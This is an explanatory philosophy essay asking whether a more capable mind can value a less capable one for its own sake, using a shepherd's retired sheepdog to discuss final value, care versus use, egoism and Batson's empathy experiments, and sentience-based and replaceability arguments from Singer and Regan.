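# Can a more capable mind value a less capable one for its own sake?

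## What the question asks

Whether one mind can value a much less capable mind for its own sake is a question in ethics and the theory of value. It arises between adults and infants, humans and animals, and humans and any mind, real or imagined, that far exceeds theirs. For example, a shepherd may keep a fourteen-year-old sheepdog whose hips have failed. She can no longer gather a flock, she sleeps most of the day, and she costs him food and vet's bills. If a neighbour asks why he keeps her, he may answer that she worked for him for twelve years, that she is a good dog, or only that she is his. He knows how old she is and roughly how long she has left, which she does not, and he makes every large decision about her life.

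### Two distinctions in value

While the dog worked, she had instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to something else. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because they get what they need, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answers reach something that "just is" good, and its goodness explains why the earlier things are good. A thing can have both kinds of value at once, so the dog's working years do not show that she was only a tool. Her retirement makes the case clearer because she is no longer very useful.

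Philosophers long treated "valuable for its own sake" and "valuable in itself" as the same idea. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) set the terms of the modern debate, proposed asking whether a thing would still be good if it existed in complete isolation. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that the two ideas belong to separate distinctions. The distinction between final and instrumental value concerns whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value concerns whether a thing's value comes from properties it has in itself, such as being round, or from its relations to other things, such as being loved.

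Once the contrasts are separated, a thing can have final value because of its relations. Korsgaard's examples include mink coats and "gorgeously enameled frying pans". Nobody would care about such a pan if people did not cook, so its value depends on its relation to cooks. Yet people want the pan for itself, much as the buyer of a mink coat would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept out the cold better. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, gives an example closer to the sheepdog, the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared enslaved people in the rebel states free. The pen served its important purpose long ago, but Kagan suggests that, because of that history, we could still reasonably value it for its own sake, and that the world would be poorer without it. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, adds that being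 rare, or having belonged to a particular person or animal, might also give a thing final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2005), in *A Distinction in Value*, extend the claim from things to persons.

If only intrinsic properties could give final value, then "she worked for me for twelve years" and "she is mine" would be the wrong kind of answer to the neighbour. The dog's worth would have to rest on what she is apart from the shepherd, and a less capable mind might be found to have less worth on that basis. But if Korsgaard is right, a shared history can be a reason to value the dog for her own sake.

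Tucker disputes the examples in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, arguing that the pen cannot have final value on any account its defenders give. If the pen has final value, he reasons, that is because it was useful, and it was useful because what it brought about had worth. "Because" carries through both steps, so the pen has its value because something else has value, which makes the pen's value derivative. He calls what people feel for such objects sentimental value. A defender could reply that the pen matters simply for having been the means, whatever the worth of the end, but that seems strained, since few people would treasure the pen if the document had done harm.

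Tucker's argument applies to the sheepdog only if the shepherd values her solely for the good her work did, and he may have another reason. A warm bed is good for the dog and a painful hip is bad for her, while nothing is good or bad for a pen in that way. This relation is central to Korsgaard's later work. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) claims that whatever is good must be good for someone, meaning, at least primarily, a human being or an animal. On her view, even a hammer's virtues, such as being heavy enough to drive a nail and light enough to swing, are ways of being good for a creature with arms and hands. Her thesis is a strong one (Moore thought "good for someone" made no sense), but the point about the dog requires only that things can go well or badly for her.

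"For its own sake" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. A collector may value a rare parrot for its own sake as he values a rare stamp, with no thought of selling it and no interest in whether the parrot's life goes well. Caring for another goes further, because it means wanting the other's good for the other's sake. The stamp might be valuable for its own sake, but nobody can care for it in this sense.

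### Valuing, being valuable, and fit

Valuing is an attitude the shepherd has, whereas being valuable is a feature of the dog. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) starts from the conditions that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed for valuing a thing non-instrumentally. The valuer believes the thing is good or worthy, is open to a range of emotions about it, experiences those emotions as appropriate, and treats facts about it as reasons to act. For the shepherd, this would mean believing the dog has worth, worrying when she stops eating, feeling that the worry is appropriate, and getting up at night to care for her.

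Kubala argues that believing something is valuable and caring about it can each occur without the other. A reader can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature without feeling drawn to them. Rafael, a football fan Kubala invents, comes to follow the German team with real hope and disappointment while still thinking football is a waste of time. Similarly, a very capable being might correctly judge that a less capable one has great worth and be unmoved by it, or it might be attached to a creature it considers trivial.

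An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, whether or not anyone has the attitude or gains by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that to be lovable is to merit love, not merely to be someone whom people do or could love. Some philosophers define value this way. On the account that Rabinowicz (2013) sets out, a thing has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for its effects. Others reverse the explanation, holding that it is fitting to value things because they are valuable. Both groups can agree that the things that have value are the things it is fitting to value.

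The benefits of valuing something do not make it fitting to value. Suppose an evil demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. You then have an excellent reason to value the mud, if you can, but the mud does not merit it. Similarly, if the shepherd stood to inherit money on condition that he loved his dog, the money would do nothing to make her lovable.

Another stock example is a world that contains happy egrets but no being able to value anything. The birds' pleasure still seems to be worth something. Defenders of the fitting-attitude account often reply that it is fitting for beings outside that world, such as us, to value it. If they are right, a creature's worth does not depend on a cleverer creature being there to notice it.

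Achs and Na'aman, however, argue in *The Subtleties of Fit* that an object's value does not settle who can fittingly hold an attitude toward it, when, or how. A stranger's prize may be something to be proud of, but it would be odd for a newspaper reader to feel proud of it. A man may be lovable, but his partner may still love him in the wrong way, as if he were her son. So even if the old dog merits love, it does not follow that everyone who hears of her should love her, or that this love should resemble love for a friend. Nor does it follow that a mind that surpasses her by much more than the shepherd does would be in the right position to love her.

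### Standing, status and the gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a being has moral status if morality must take at least some account of it for its own sake. For example, an animal has moral status if there is at least some moral reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for others. An earlier version of the entry notes that writers usually treat "moral standing" as a synonym, but this report distinguishes the two terms. A being has moral standing if it counts morally at all in its own right, and its moral status is how much, and in what ways, it counts. Two people can agree that the sheepdog has moral standing but disagree about her status, for instance about whether her pain matters as much as the same pain in a child. Lincoln's pen has no moral standing, even if it has final value.

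A capability gap is a large and lasting difference between two minds in reasoning, knowledge and power to act. There is no such gap between a teacher and a student who will catch up with her next year, because the difference won't last. Power matters too, as with a shepherd and his dog. He can plan for her, breed from her, sell her or have a vet end her life, and she can do nothing comparable to him.

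The gap between the two minds is only a difference in ability, so the less capable one need not suffer less or be morally worse. Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is separate from ability. The egrets enjoy their lives without being able to reflect on what is valuable, and a mind that reasons superbly but feels nothing is at least conceivable. Goodness of character is also separate from ability. Immanuel Kant ascribed dignity to all rational beings, including those who lack a good will, which presupposes that a being can reason and still be bad. The demon in the mud example is powerful and vile, and many kind people are not clever.

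### Valuing someone "for what it is"

People often ask whether a more capable mind could value a less capable one "for what it is", which can mean three things. A shepherd may value his dog for her qualities, such as her patience and her steadiness around children. He may value her as a fine example of her kind, the working collie. Or he may value her as this individual, the dog he has had since she was eight weeks old.

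The readings differ on what he would lose if she were replaced by a younger dog with the same patience and steadiness. If he valued only her qualities, he would lose nothing, and he would gain if the new dog had more of them. If he valued her as a specimen of her breed, another good collie would do. If he valued her as this individual, he would lose the very thing he cared about. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, draws the relevant distinction between two ways a thing can have final value. It may be the ultimate concern, the one on whose behalf there is reason to act, or it may only contribute value to something larger. History tends to produce attachments to individuals. Matthes observes in *Engaging with the Past* that people commonly assume that what they value for its history is irreplaceable, although he thinks the assumption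 needs examining.

To care for another, in the sense of wanting their good for their own sake, is to care about the individual rather than their qualities. Those qualities can still explain how the care began. A shepherd may come to care for a dog because she is patient, and care just as much if her patience fades with age.

### Four questions in one word

The word "can" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks whether a much more capable mind can care about a less capable one may want to know whether such care is possible, fitting, required, or likely.

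One genuine case is enough to show that a more capable mind can value a less capable one for its own sake. If a shepherd wants what is good for his dog for her sake, then such care is possible across a gap in capability at least as wide as theirs. The only remaining doubts are whether he does want it for her sake, rather than for company or a good opinion of himself, and whether care is possible across wider gaps. Showing that care is impossible across some gap requires an argument about what care involves and a reason to think the gap rules that out. For example, one might argue that caring for another requires understanding what is good for them, and that the gap prevents this understanding.

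Whether it is fitting for a more capable mind to care about a less capable one depends on the worth of the less capable mind and on the position of the one who would care. A thing's value depends on its other features, so evidence that a dog feels pain, remembers, or grows attached to people is evidence about what she merits. The number of people who care about dogs doesn't settle what dogs merit. If every farmer in a county kept his old dogs, or every farmer shot them, the dogs would merit neither more nor less.

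Saying that a mind must value another is a stronger claim than saying that it would be fitting to do so. Kubala points out that people can judge the worth of any number of things but have the time and feeling to value only a few, and it would be strange if everyone had to love every worthy thing. Treatment is also distinct from attitude. The shepherd may owe the dog food and relief from pain, but he could provide both without feeling any affection. The arguments that bear on this question are about duty, including whom a duty is owed to. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* explains that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that we must take the interests of a being like the dog into account but owe this to no one in particular. On rights-based views, we owe the duty to the being itself.

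Whether more capable minds will value less capable ones is a question of fact and prediction. The evidence is how minds with power over weaker ones have behaved, under what pressures, and what is known about where their motives came from. Arguments about worth help with the prediction only if we also assume that more capable minds tend to value what is worth valuing. Someone could be certain that an old dog deserves care and have no idea whether her next owner will give her any.

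## How to tell care for another's sake from disguised use

The neighbour may still suspect that the shepherd keeps the old dog because it barks at strangers, or because he enjoys his reputation as a man who looks after his animals. Anyone who gains from another creature has a motive to keep it alive, fed and calm, and from outside this can look just like care. Four tests help to tell the two apart: whether the valuer still values the other once it is no longer useful, whether an equally useful substitute would do as well, whether the valuer will make sacrifices for the other, and whether the valuer aims at the other's own good.

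### The four tests

In *Selections from Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people who are friends for some advantage usually part when it ends, because they loved only the advantage. Similarly, a farmer who gets rid of each dog the week it stops working probably valued only its work. Keeping a dog after it stops working is weaker evidence of care, because people also keep useless things out of habit or to avoid upsetting their children.

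Some creatures stay useful all their lives, and then it helps to imagine a substitute. Suppose that in the dog's best years another farmer had offered to swap her for a dog who worked just as well. If the shepherd would have lost nothing he minded losing, he valued only the work. Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A thing with a price can make way for an equivalent, but rational beings have a dignity that is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, "above all price". Accepting a swap does not always show a lack of care, though. A nurse will look after whoever is in the bed, but if she cares about her patients she will still want to know how yesterday's patient is doing. (Whether one happy animal makes up for the loss of another, and whether a lover should exchange his beloved for someone better, are further disputes.)

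A sacrifice is evidence of care for another's sake only if it exceeds what the valuer expects to get back. The owner of a promising racehorse may pay a large vet's bill as an investment. Even heroic sacrifice may be self-interested, as *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) points out, since it can bring glory or freedom from guilt. A refusal to pay doesn't prove indifference either, because the shepherd might love his dog and be unable to afford her operation.

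The remaining test is whether the valuer aims at the other's own good. This test comes closest to what care is, and it also needs the most explanation, because we have to know what it means to want someone's good for their sake.

### What someone who cares wants

Darwall argues in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) that caring for someone means wanting their good as an end and wanting it for their sake. A person can do the first without the second. John Stuart Mill thought that people come to want money for itself because they have long associated it with what it buys, and a desire for another's good might arise in the same way. For example, a farm manager might spend years raising his herd's health scores to earn a bonus, and still want high scores after the bonus has gone. He wants the cows to do well as an end, but he need not care about any of them. Darwall thinks the difference shows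 in the emotions. If someone we care about is suffering, we feel sad on their behalf, whereas if we only desired their welfare, we would feel frustrated or disappointed.

Darwall also explains a dog's good in terms of care, whereas the usual view treats care as a response to a good that is already there. On his view, to say that a warm bed is good for the dog is to say that anyone who cares about her should want it for her. He imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on every other fact and still disagree about whether this belief is good for him. Darwall thinks they must be disagreeing about whether someone who cared about the novelist should want him to have it.

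A reviewer in Metapsychology worries that it is circular to define welfare in terms of care, as Darwall does in *Welfare and Rational Care*, because caring about someone ordinarily means wanting what is good for her. Darwall answers that care is a real psychological state, which we can recognise and refer to without defining it. We often explain that a man wants good things for his daughter because he cares about her, but never that he cares about her because he wants good things for her. The reviewer doubts that this is enough. But the dispute is about whether care or welfare is the more basic idea, and both sides accept that someone who cares for a dog wants what is good for it.

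What is good for the shepherd's dog may not be what she wants. In Darwall's example, a parent may treat a toddler's refusal to eat broccoli only as a sign that eating it would be unpleasant or frustrating for the child. Once the child is a competent adult, his wishes have weight of their own, and giving them that weight is respect, which Darwall distinguishes from care. So a more capable being can override many of a less capable one's wishes and still care for it, as the shepherd does when he doesn't let his dog eat chocolate. This also makes use easier to disguise, because he can say that a cold kennel is best for her and she can't contradict him. Whether he changes his mind when he finds her shivering is better evidence of care than what he says.

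### Five cases

The table applies the tests to a typical version of each case.

| Case | Survives loss of usefulness? | Would a substitute do? | Cost beyond any return? | Aims at the other's own good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retired sheepdog | Yes, she can no longer work | No | Yes, food and vet's bills | Yes, if he treats her hip to ease her pain |
| A racehorse whose owner wants prize money | No, the owner sells it when it stops winning | Yes, any horse as fast | No, the bills are an investment | Only where its good affects its speed |
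| A zoo leopard in a breeding programme | For her keeper, perhaps; for the programme, no | For the programme, yes; for the keeper, no | The keeper may sit up with her when she is ill | The keeper may; the programme's aim is more cubs |
| A pinned butterfly in a collection | Yes, the collector never needed it for anything | No, if it is the one his grandfather caught | Yes, he may refuse a good price for it | No, it is dead and nothing can benefit it |
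| A friend who is also a good plumber | Yes, if the friendship outlasts his retirement | No, another plumber would only fix the pipes | Yes, such as a night at the hospital | Yes |

The leopard's row has two answers because the tests apply to someone's attitude, and people can have different attitudes to the same animal. The racehorse's owner might see it only as an asset, while the groom who feeds it every morning loves it. So whether racehorses or zoo animals are valued for their own sake depends on whose attitude we are asking about.

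A collector's butterfly does well on every test except the last. The collector values it for its own sake, as someone else might value a rare stamp, but he does not care about its welfare. If he caught it himself, it died because he valued it, even if he admired it more than anyone else did. A creature may therefore be unsafe even when a more capable being values it for its own sake.

In his discussion of friendship, Aristotle says it would be ridiculous to claim that a man who is fond of wine wishes the wine well. At most he wishes it to keep, so that he can have it, whereas a friend should wish his friend good things for the friend's sake. Unlike the drinker, a collector doesn't plan to use up what he keeps, but he too wants a thing preserved, and preserving it does it no good. Aristotle adds that fondness for wine is not friendship because the wine cannot return it. That matters less here,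 because he allows that someone can wish another well without any return. He calls this goodwill (or "kindliness") and keeps the word "friendship" for cases where the feeling is mutual and both know it. So a shepherd's care for his dog would be care even if she were indifferent to him.

Darwall would extend care further than many people do. He says that if we can sensibly care about a species or a natural place for its own sake, then it has a welfare, even though nothing can seem good or bad to it. A collector might claim to care in this way about a species of butterfly whose members he kills. Even if he does, his care for the species doesn't benefit the butterfly he has pinned.

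### Use without mere use

The plumber in the table is useful, and his friend does nothing wrong by asking him to look at the boiler. Aristotle says that good people who are friends for each other's sake are also useful to each other. Kant's rule about using people also allows this. He says we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and "never merely as a means". This forbids using people as though they were nothing more than useful. Without the word "merely", the rule would also forbid posting a letter, because that makes use of the postman.

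Kant applied this rule only to rational beings, and it concerns how to treat them rather than how to feel about them. But the same reasoning works for care. For twelve years the shepherd sent his dog up the hill to bring down the sheep, and he could also have wanted her to flourish for her own sake. Both motives would usually have led him to do the same things, such as giving her good food and a dry place to sleep, so his ordinary behaviour would not have shown which of them he had.

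Care for another's sake shows when the other's good conflicts with their usefulness. Suppose a shepherd's dog comes home limping while forty ewes are still on the hill. If the shepherd leaves the ewes until morning, and not only to save her leg for next week's work, then her good matters to him for its own sake. He need not always put her first. Loving parents sometimes ask a tired child to help. But if her good never changes anything he does, it is hard to see what his care consists in.

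### Does all care serve the carer?

Someone could accept the tests but object that they catch only the cruder kinds of use. The shepherd enjoys the dog's company and would feel guilty if he had her put down, so perhaps he has been serving himself all along. The French moralist La Rochefoucauld wrote that the most disinterested love is "but a kind of bargain" in which self-love expects to gain (quoted by the psychologist Daniel Batson in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, National Humanities Center, 2009). The general view that people always act, in the end, for their own benefit is called psychological egoism.

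The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguishes instrumental desires from ultimate ones. It gives the example of a woman who wants an espresso, believes the best one is on Main Street, and so comes to want to go there. Her desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, because she has it only as a way to satisfy her desire for the espresso. An ultimate desire is one that she does not have for the sake of satisfying another. Egoists claim that every ultimate desire is self-interested, so a single ultimate desire for someone else's well-being would refute them.

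Joseph Butler, an English bishop who attacked egoism in his sermons of 1726, argued that satisfaction often depends on wanting something other than satisfaction. We enjoy eating food and would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Likewise, if the shepherd is pleased to see his dog comfortable, it is because he already wanted her to be. Butler also pointed out that revenge can make people want to harm someone at their own expense. This desire is neither self-interested nor kind, so egoism could be false even if no one were altruistic.

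The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the reply in his essay *Psychological Egoism*, which retells a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was arguing to a fellow coach passenger that all men act from selfishness when he saw a sow whose piglets were drowning in a swamp. He stopped the coach and pulled them out. When his companion asked what had become of selfishness, Lincoln said the rescue was purely selfish, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg asks why Lincoln would have lost his peace of mind if he hadn't cared about the pigs. He also borrows William James's comparison to a steamer, which burns coal on every crossing but isn't sent across the ocean in order to burn coal.

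These replies show that getting satisfaction from helping does not make the help selfish, but they don't show that any help is unselfish. An egoist can still say that Lincoln found the pigs' squealing painful and rescued them to stop his own pain. Bernard Mandeville explained the rescue of a baby in much this way, and In-Mind's *Altruism* classes his account as "aversive-arousal reduction", which means helping to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. This version of egoism predicts that walking away should suit the helper as well as helping, if it also stops the feeling.

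### Batson's easy-escape experiment

Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) tested the prediction in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* Each participant, a student, watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while working on a task. Elaine was an accomplice, and the broadcast was a recording. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

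The experimenters varied two things. They told some participants that they could go if they said no, and told others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also gave each participant a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly Elaine's. For half of them Elaine's answers closely resembled their own, which tends to raise empathy, and for the other half the answers were very different. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

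| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy (Elaine unlike the participant) | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy (Elaine like the participant) | 91% | 82% |

Most low-empathy students helped when refusing meant having to keep watching, but few helped when they could leave, as the egoist expects. The high-empathy students helped whether or not they could leave, which is what we would expect if they wanted Elaine's suffering to stop. Each group had only eleven students, so 91% is ten people. But Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments that varied escape in other ways and used another person in need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a study by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), with 680 online participants, that supported the link between empathy and helping. In one study, Batson's team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful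 but not harmful", and then even those who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. That is compatible with altruism, since a person can want another's good for its own sake and want even more to avoid pain. However, we can learn little from these experiments about wide gaps between minds, because the empathy came from Elaine's resemblance to the participant.

Critics of Batson looked for selfish motives that leaving the room would not satisfy. The high-empathy students may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left, so only helping would bring relief. Lincoln's remark about his peace of mind fits this explanation well, since his coach was already taking him away from the noise. To test it, Stocks and colleagues (2009) varied how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the victim, and found that empathy was associated with helping even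 when they thought it would be easy.

People might also help because they fear what others will think. Fultz and colleagues (1986) had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then offered them a chance to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody, including Janet, would know if they declined. Among these students, those who had been asked to imagine Janet's feelings still offered more time than those who had been asked to read the notes objectively.

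Cialdini and his colleagues raised a different objection in 1997, arguing that people help because they feel a sense of oneness with the other person. They measured this partly by asking participants to choose among pairs of overlapping circles. If the helper no longer distinguishes herself from the person she helps, the help is hardly altruistic. But people who choose heavily overlapping circles presumably feel close or alike, and do not believe that they are literally one person. A woman who saves money for her twin is not saving for her own old age, however alike the two are. Batson's team also ran two experiments designed to avoid problems in Cialdini's method, and empathy again led to helping.

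Some selfish explanations remain. A participant who believes in an all-knowing God cannot think her refusal is secret, so she may help to avoid divine punishment. Others may help because they want to follow a rule their culture has taught them, which would be neither selfish nor altruistic. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that Batson's findings are impressive but "not conclusive", and that work on ruling out this rule-following motive has not begun. Studies of very young children may help a little, since an eighteen-month-old probably isn't thinking about God or her reputation. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children about this age will leave a new toy to fetch a clothespin an adult has dropped, without prompting or reward. But earlier rewards may have taught them to help, and these studies control for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's do.

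The experiments make universal egoism unlikely without disproving it. Egoism is true only if every case is selfish, and its defenders have had to propose a new hidden motive each time an experiment excluded the last one. Even if egoism were true of human beings, it would be a fact about human motivation and would not rule out a mind that wants another's good as an end.

### Care that began because it paid

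Another worry is where the care comes from. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) discusses a demon like the one with the cup of mud, except that this one wants you to value him for his own sake and will make you suffer severely if you don't. Philosophers call such a threat the wrong kind of reason. It is a problem for anyone who defines a valuable thing as one we have reason to value, because the definition seems to make the demon valuable. Some who accept the definition answer that the threat is a reason to want the attitude or try to acquire it, but not a reason for the attitude itself.

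The demon's demand is also hard to meet. If you value him in order to escape punishment, you value him as a means, which is not what he asked for. To comply, you would have to come to value him some other way, perhaps by living with him and dwelling on whatever is good in him. If that worked, the threat would explain how you came to value him but would no longer be your reason for valuing him, and you might go on valuing him after he withdrew it.

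Many ordinary attachments begin because someone or something is useful. The shepherd bought his dog to work sheep. A niece may start visiting a rich aunt in the hope of an inheritance, grow fond of her, and keep visiting after the aunt leaves everything to a hospital. Parental love may also have a useful origin. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober suggest that natural selection could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare because parents with that desire left more descendants. A mother with this desire wants her child to be well and may never think about descendants.

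Piccinini and Schulz (2019) think that such origins matter but are not decisive. They distinguish a desire's content, such as the well-being of a stray cat, from the process that produced it. Some processes evolved only because they benefited the creature that had them, and learning from reward is their main example. If rewards have taught someone to want another's good as an end, Piccinini and Schulz still count the result as altruism, but call it "non-classical" because its source was selfish.

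Their distinction seems right, since what matters is what keeps the desire going now, and the niece's present fondness is real even though it began in greed. Her visits after the change of will would be hard to explain on a stricter view, in which a desire that began in calculation stays instrumental for life. A more serious difficulty is that rewards may still be keeping the desire going without her noticing. If the aunt's house is always warm and the dinners are good, the niece may sincerely want her aunt to be happy, yet visit less once the dinners stop. The loss of usefulness is a good test here because it can reveal a motive that even the carer does not know about.

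Darwall's account explains why care can feel so different from its causes. To care about someone, he says, is partly to see them as worth caring about, and this apparent worth, rather than the fact that one cares, makes their good seem a reason to act. If the demon's victim succeeds in caring about the demon, he will see it as worth caring about and be wrong. The shepherd may also have come to care for his dog because of what she did for him, but that does not make him wrong about her. Whether he is right depends on what she is like and on what they have been to each other.

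## Capacities that could give a less capable mind worth

Leaving aside the history she shares with the shepherd, the sheepdog merits care only if something about her gives her worth, and it is unlikely to be cleverness. Philosophers have usually looked for some other capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, that makes it fitting to value whoever has it. They can then argue in four steps:

1. The less capable mind has a certain capacity, C.
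2. C makes it fitting to value its bearer for its own sake.
3. What it is fitting to value does not depend on how capable the valuer is.
4. So it is fitting for a more capable mind to value the less capable one for its own sake.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth. The third step fits ordinary cases well, though it may look odd. A vet understands a dog's broken leg far better than a six-year-old does, and the dog merits sympathy from both. The third step rules out only the valuer's greater intelligence as a relevant difference. Other facts about the valuer can matter, as they do for pride in a prize.

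Most of the difficulty lies in choosing C, the capacity that gives a mind worth. If C is too demanding, the less capable mind won't have it. If C comes in degrees and worth rises with it, a far more capable mind might grant that we have some worth but find the amount too small to bother with. The best-known candidates are sentience, being the subject of a life, rational nature, and having a good that matters to oneself.

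### Sentience

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, thought that what mattered was whether a creature can suffer, which does not depend on reason or speech. He remarked that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, but he considered the comparison irrelevant.

Peter Singer (2011) argues in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*, that sentience is enough to bring a being under the principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives similar interests similar weight, whoever has them. A stone has no interests because it cannot suffer, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. If a dog and a man are in equal pain, the two pains count equally. Equal consideration need not lead to equal treatment, and Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, repeats Singer's remark that it would be absurd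 to talk of a dog's right to vote. She also quotes his argument that intelligence should not affect how much a being's interests count. Even if one group of people turned out to be naturally more intelligent than another, he argues, that would not justify giving less weight to the other group's needs.

Sentience as a basis for worth includes infants, dogs, mice and any other being that can feel. Feelings vary in strength, but the principle requires comparing individual interests, not whole minds. A far more capable mind with a mild headache would therefore have to admit that a human's broken leg was more serious. Its feelings might be so intense that ours seldom outweighed them, but it could not disregard ours merely because we are less capable.

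Steinbock agrees that anyone's pain gives us a reason to prevent it, but she denies that equal pains always have equal weight. She says we would admire a Catholic charity that fed all hungry children, first come, first served, whatever their religion, but would think differently of one that applied the same policy to children and dogs. If she fed her own dog and let a child she didn't know go hungry, she would probably feel guilty, even if she loved the dog more. She explains this by saying that human beings can take moral responsibility, can treat another's need as a reason to act, and want not to be the instrument of someone else's will, whereas we cannot reason with rats that invade a house and bite the children.

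This objection concerns how much the dog counts, and it leaves her pain as a reason in its own right. It is also risky for people to rely on if they might one day be the less capable party. Steinbock thinks a minimal level of intelligence is enough for the privileged position, and human beings are safely above that level. But a mind far more capable than ours might find us as hard to reason with as we find rats, and Steinbock would have to explain why the threshold should be one that humans happen to meet.

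### Replaceable minds

Another objection to basing worth on sentience is that it leads us to value feelings rather than the one who has them. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating bacon by arguing that without demand for it there would be hardly any pigs. Singer calls this the replaceability argument. If a farmer kills one pig painlessly and breeds another that lives as pleasantly, the second pig's pleasure makes up for what the first one lost. Singer thinks utilitarians who hold the "total" view have to agree, at least in principle, because on that view we should produce as much happiness as possible, even by bringing new beings into existence to enjoy it. A pig is then like a receptacle for something valuable, and breaking a receptacle does no harm if the contents can go into another.

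Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, compares the individual, as utilitarians see it, to a cup. The liquid may be sweet or bitter, and the sweeter the better, but the cup itself is worth nothing. He illustrates the danger of this view with his Aunt Bea, who is old, rich and sour-tempered and wants to go on living. Suppose he could secretly kill her, inherit her money, and give a large share of it to a children's hospital. If the children's gains exceed her loss, utilitarianism makes killing her his duty.

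If Regan is right, a utilitarian who starts from sentience can conclude only that it is fitting to value a less capable mind's pleasures for their own sake, and the mind itself as the place where they occur. This kind of valuing fails the substitute test, since another happy animal would do as well. A far more capable mind that valued us this way might replace the whole human population with a slightly happier one and think it had lost nothing.

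Singer warns against taking the image too seriously, because nobody can pour pleasure from one mind into another. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since a new mind with its own pleasures keeps the total just as high. His main reply depends on a different kind of utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences rather than produce pleasure. A self-aware being sees itself as existing over time and has preferences about its future, such as finishing a degree, having children or staying alive. Killing it thwarts those preferences, and the birth of someone else does not satisfy them.

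A being that is conscious but not self-aware has no preferences about its own future. When it falls asleep it expects nothing, and when it wakes it has no idea that it existed before. From its own perspective, waking up is no different from dying in its sleep while another animal takes its place. So Singer thinks that such beings may be replaceable, although their pains and pleasures count while they live. He accepts that the same must hold for humans at a similar mental level. He imagines parents who breed clones of their children as organ donors. The clones' minds never develop past infancy, and the parents keep them happy until they are killed. Anyone who finds this horrifying, and does not think that species matters in itself, has a reason to doubt that animals are replaceable too.

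The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that Singer's reply protected even self-aware beings. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created to replace it also outweigh it? Singer answers that satisfying an existing preference is good, but creating a preference in order to satisfy it is not. Nobody makes himself thirsty just because he has plenty of water. We might therefore think of each new preference as a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference only cancels.

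Singer admits that on this model, it would have been better if none of us had been born. Everyone dies with some wishes unsatisfied, so even the best life leaves a small debit. To avoid this result, he adds a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences. He thinks a universe full of flourishing people, or even one with only happy sheep, would obviously be better than one with no feeling at all. But he doesn't know how to weigh the two kinds of value when they conflict. Leslie Francis, who commented on the chapter, also argues that a utilitarian must allow enough credits to outweigh a debit, so the preferences of others could still justify the killing.

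*Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) records that Singer once suggested using the total view for beings without self-consciousness and, for self-conscious beings, a view that counts only those who already exist or will exist anyway. He dropped the suggestion in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*. *Against Animal Replaceability* offers utilitarians another way to reject replaceability. The new pig exists because the farmer both killed one animal and bred another. On this proposal, a result of the two acts together is not a consequence of the killing alone, so the new pig's life does not count in favor of the killing. A farmer might reply that he plans the two acts as one policy, which should be judged as a whole.

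It is also hard to say which animals are replaceable in Singer's sense. Another reader of his chapter points out that a cow walking to greener grass has an interest in getting there, and killing her on the way would prevent it. This is true even if she has no concept of death. The sheepdog waiting at the door for the shepherd also wants something in the future, though only an hour or so away. If wanting something in the future protects a mind from being replaceable, the protection depends on what that mind wants, so a far greater mind with plans for the next ten thousand years could not call us replaceable just because our plans are shorter.

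### Being the subject of a life

Regan thinks the mistake was to give value to the contents of the cup rather than to the individual. He bases the individual's "inherent value" on being the subject of a life, which means being a conscious creature that wants, believes, remembers and expects things, and whose life goes well or badly for it whatever use it is to anyone else. In his 1983 book, also called *The Case for Animal Rights*, he counted normal mammals over a year old and some birds as subjects of a life. He says rivers and trees may have inherent value too, but we don't need to settle this to know that a calf has it.

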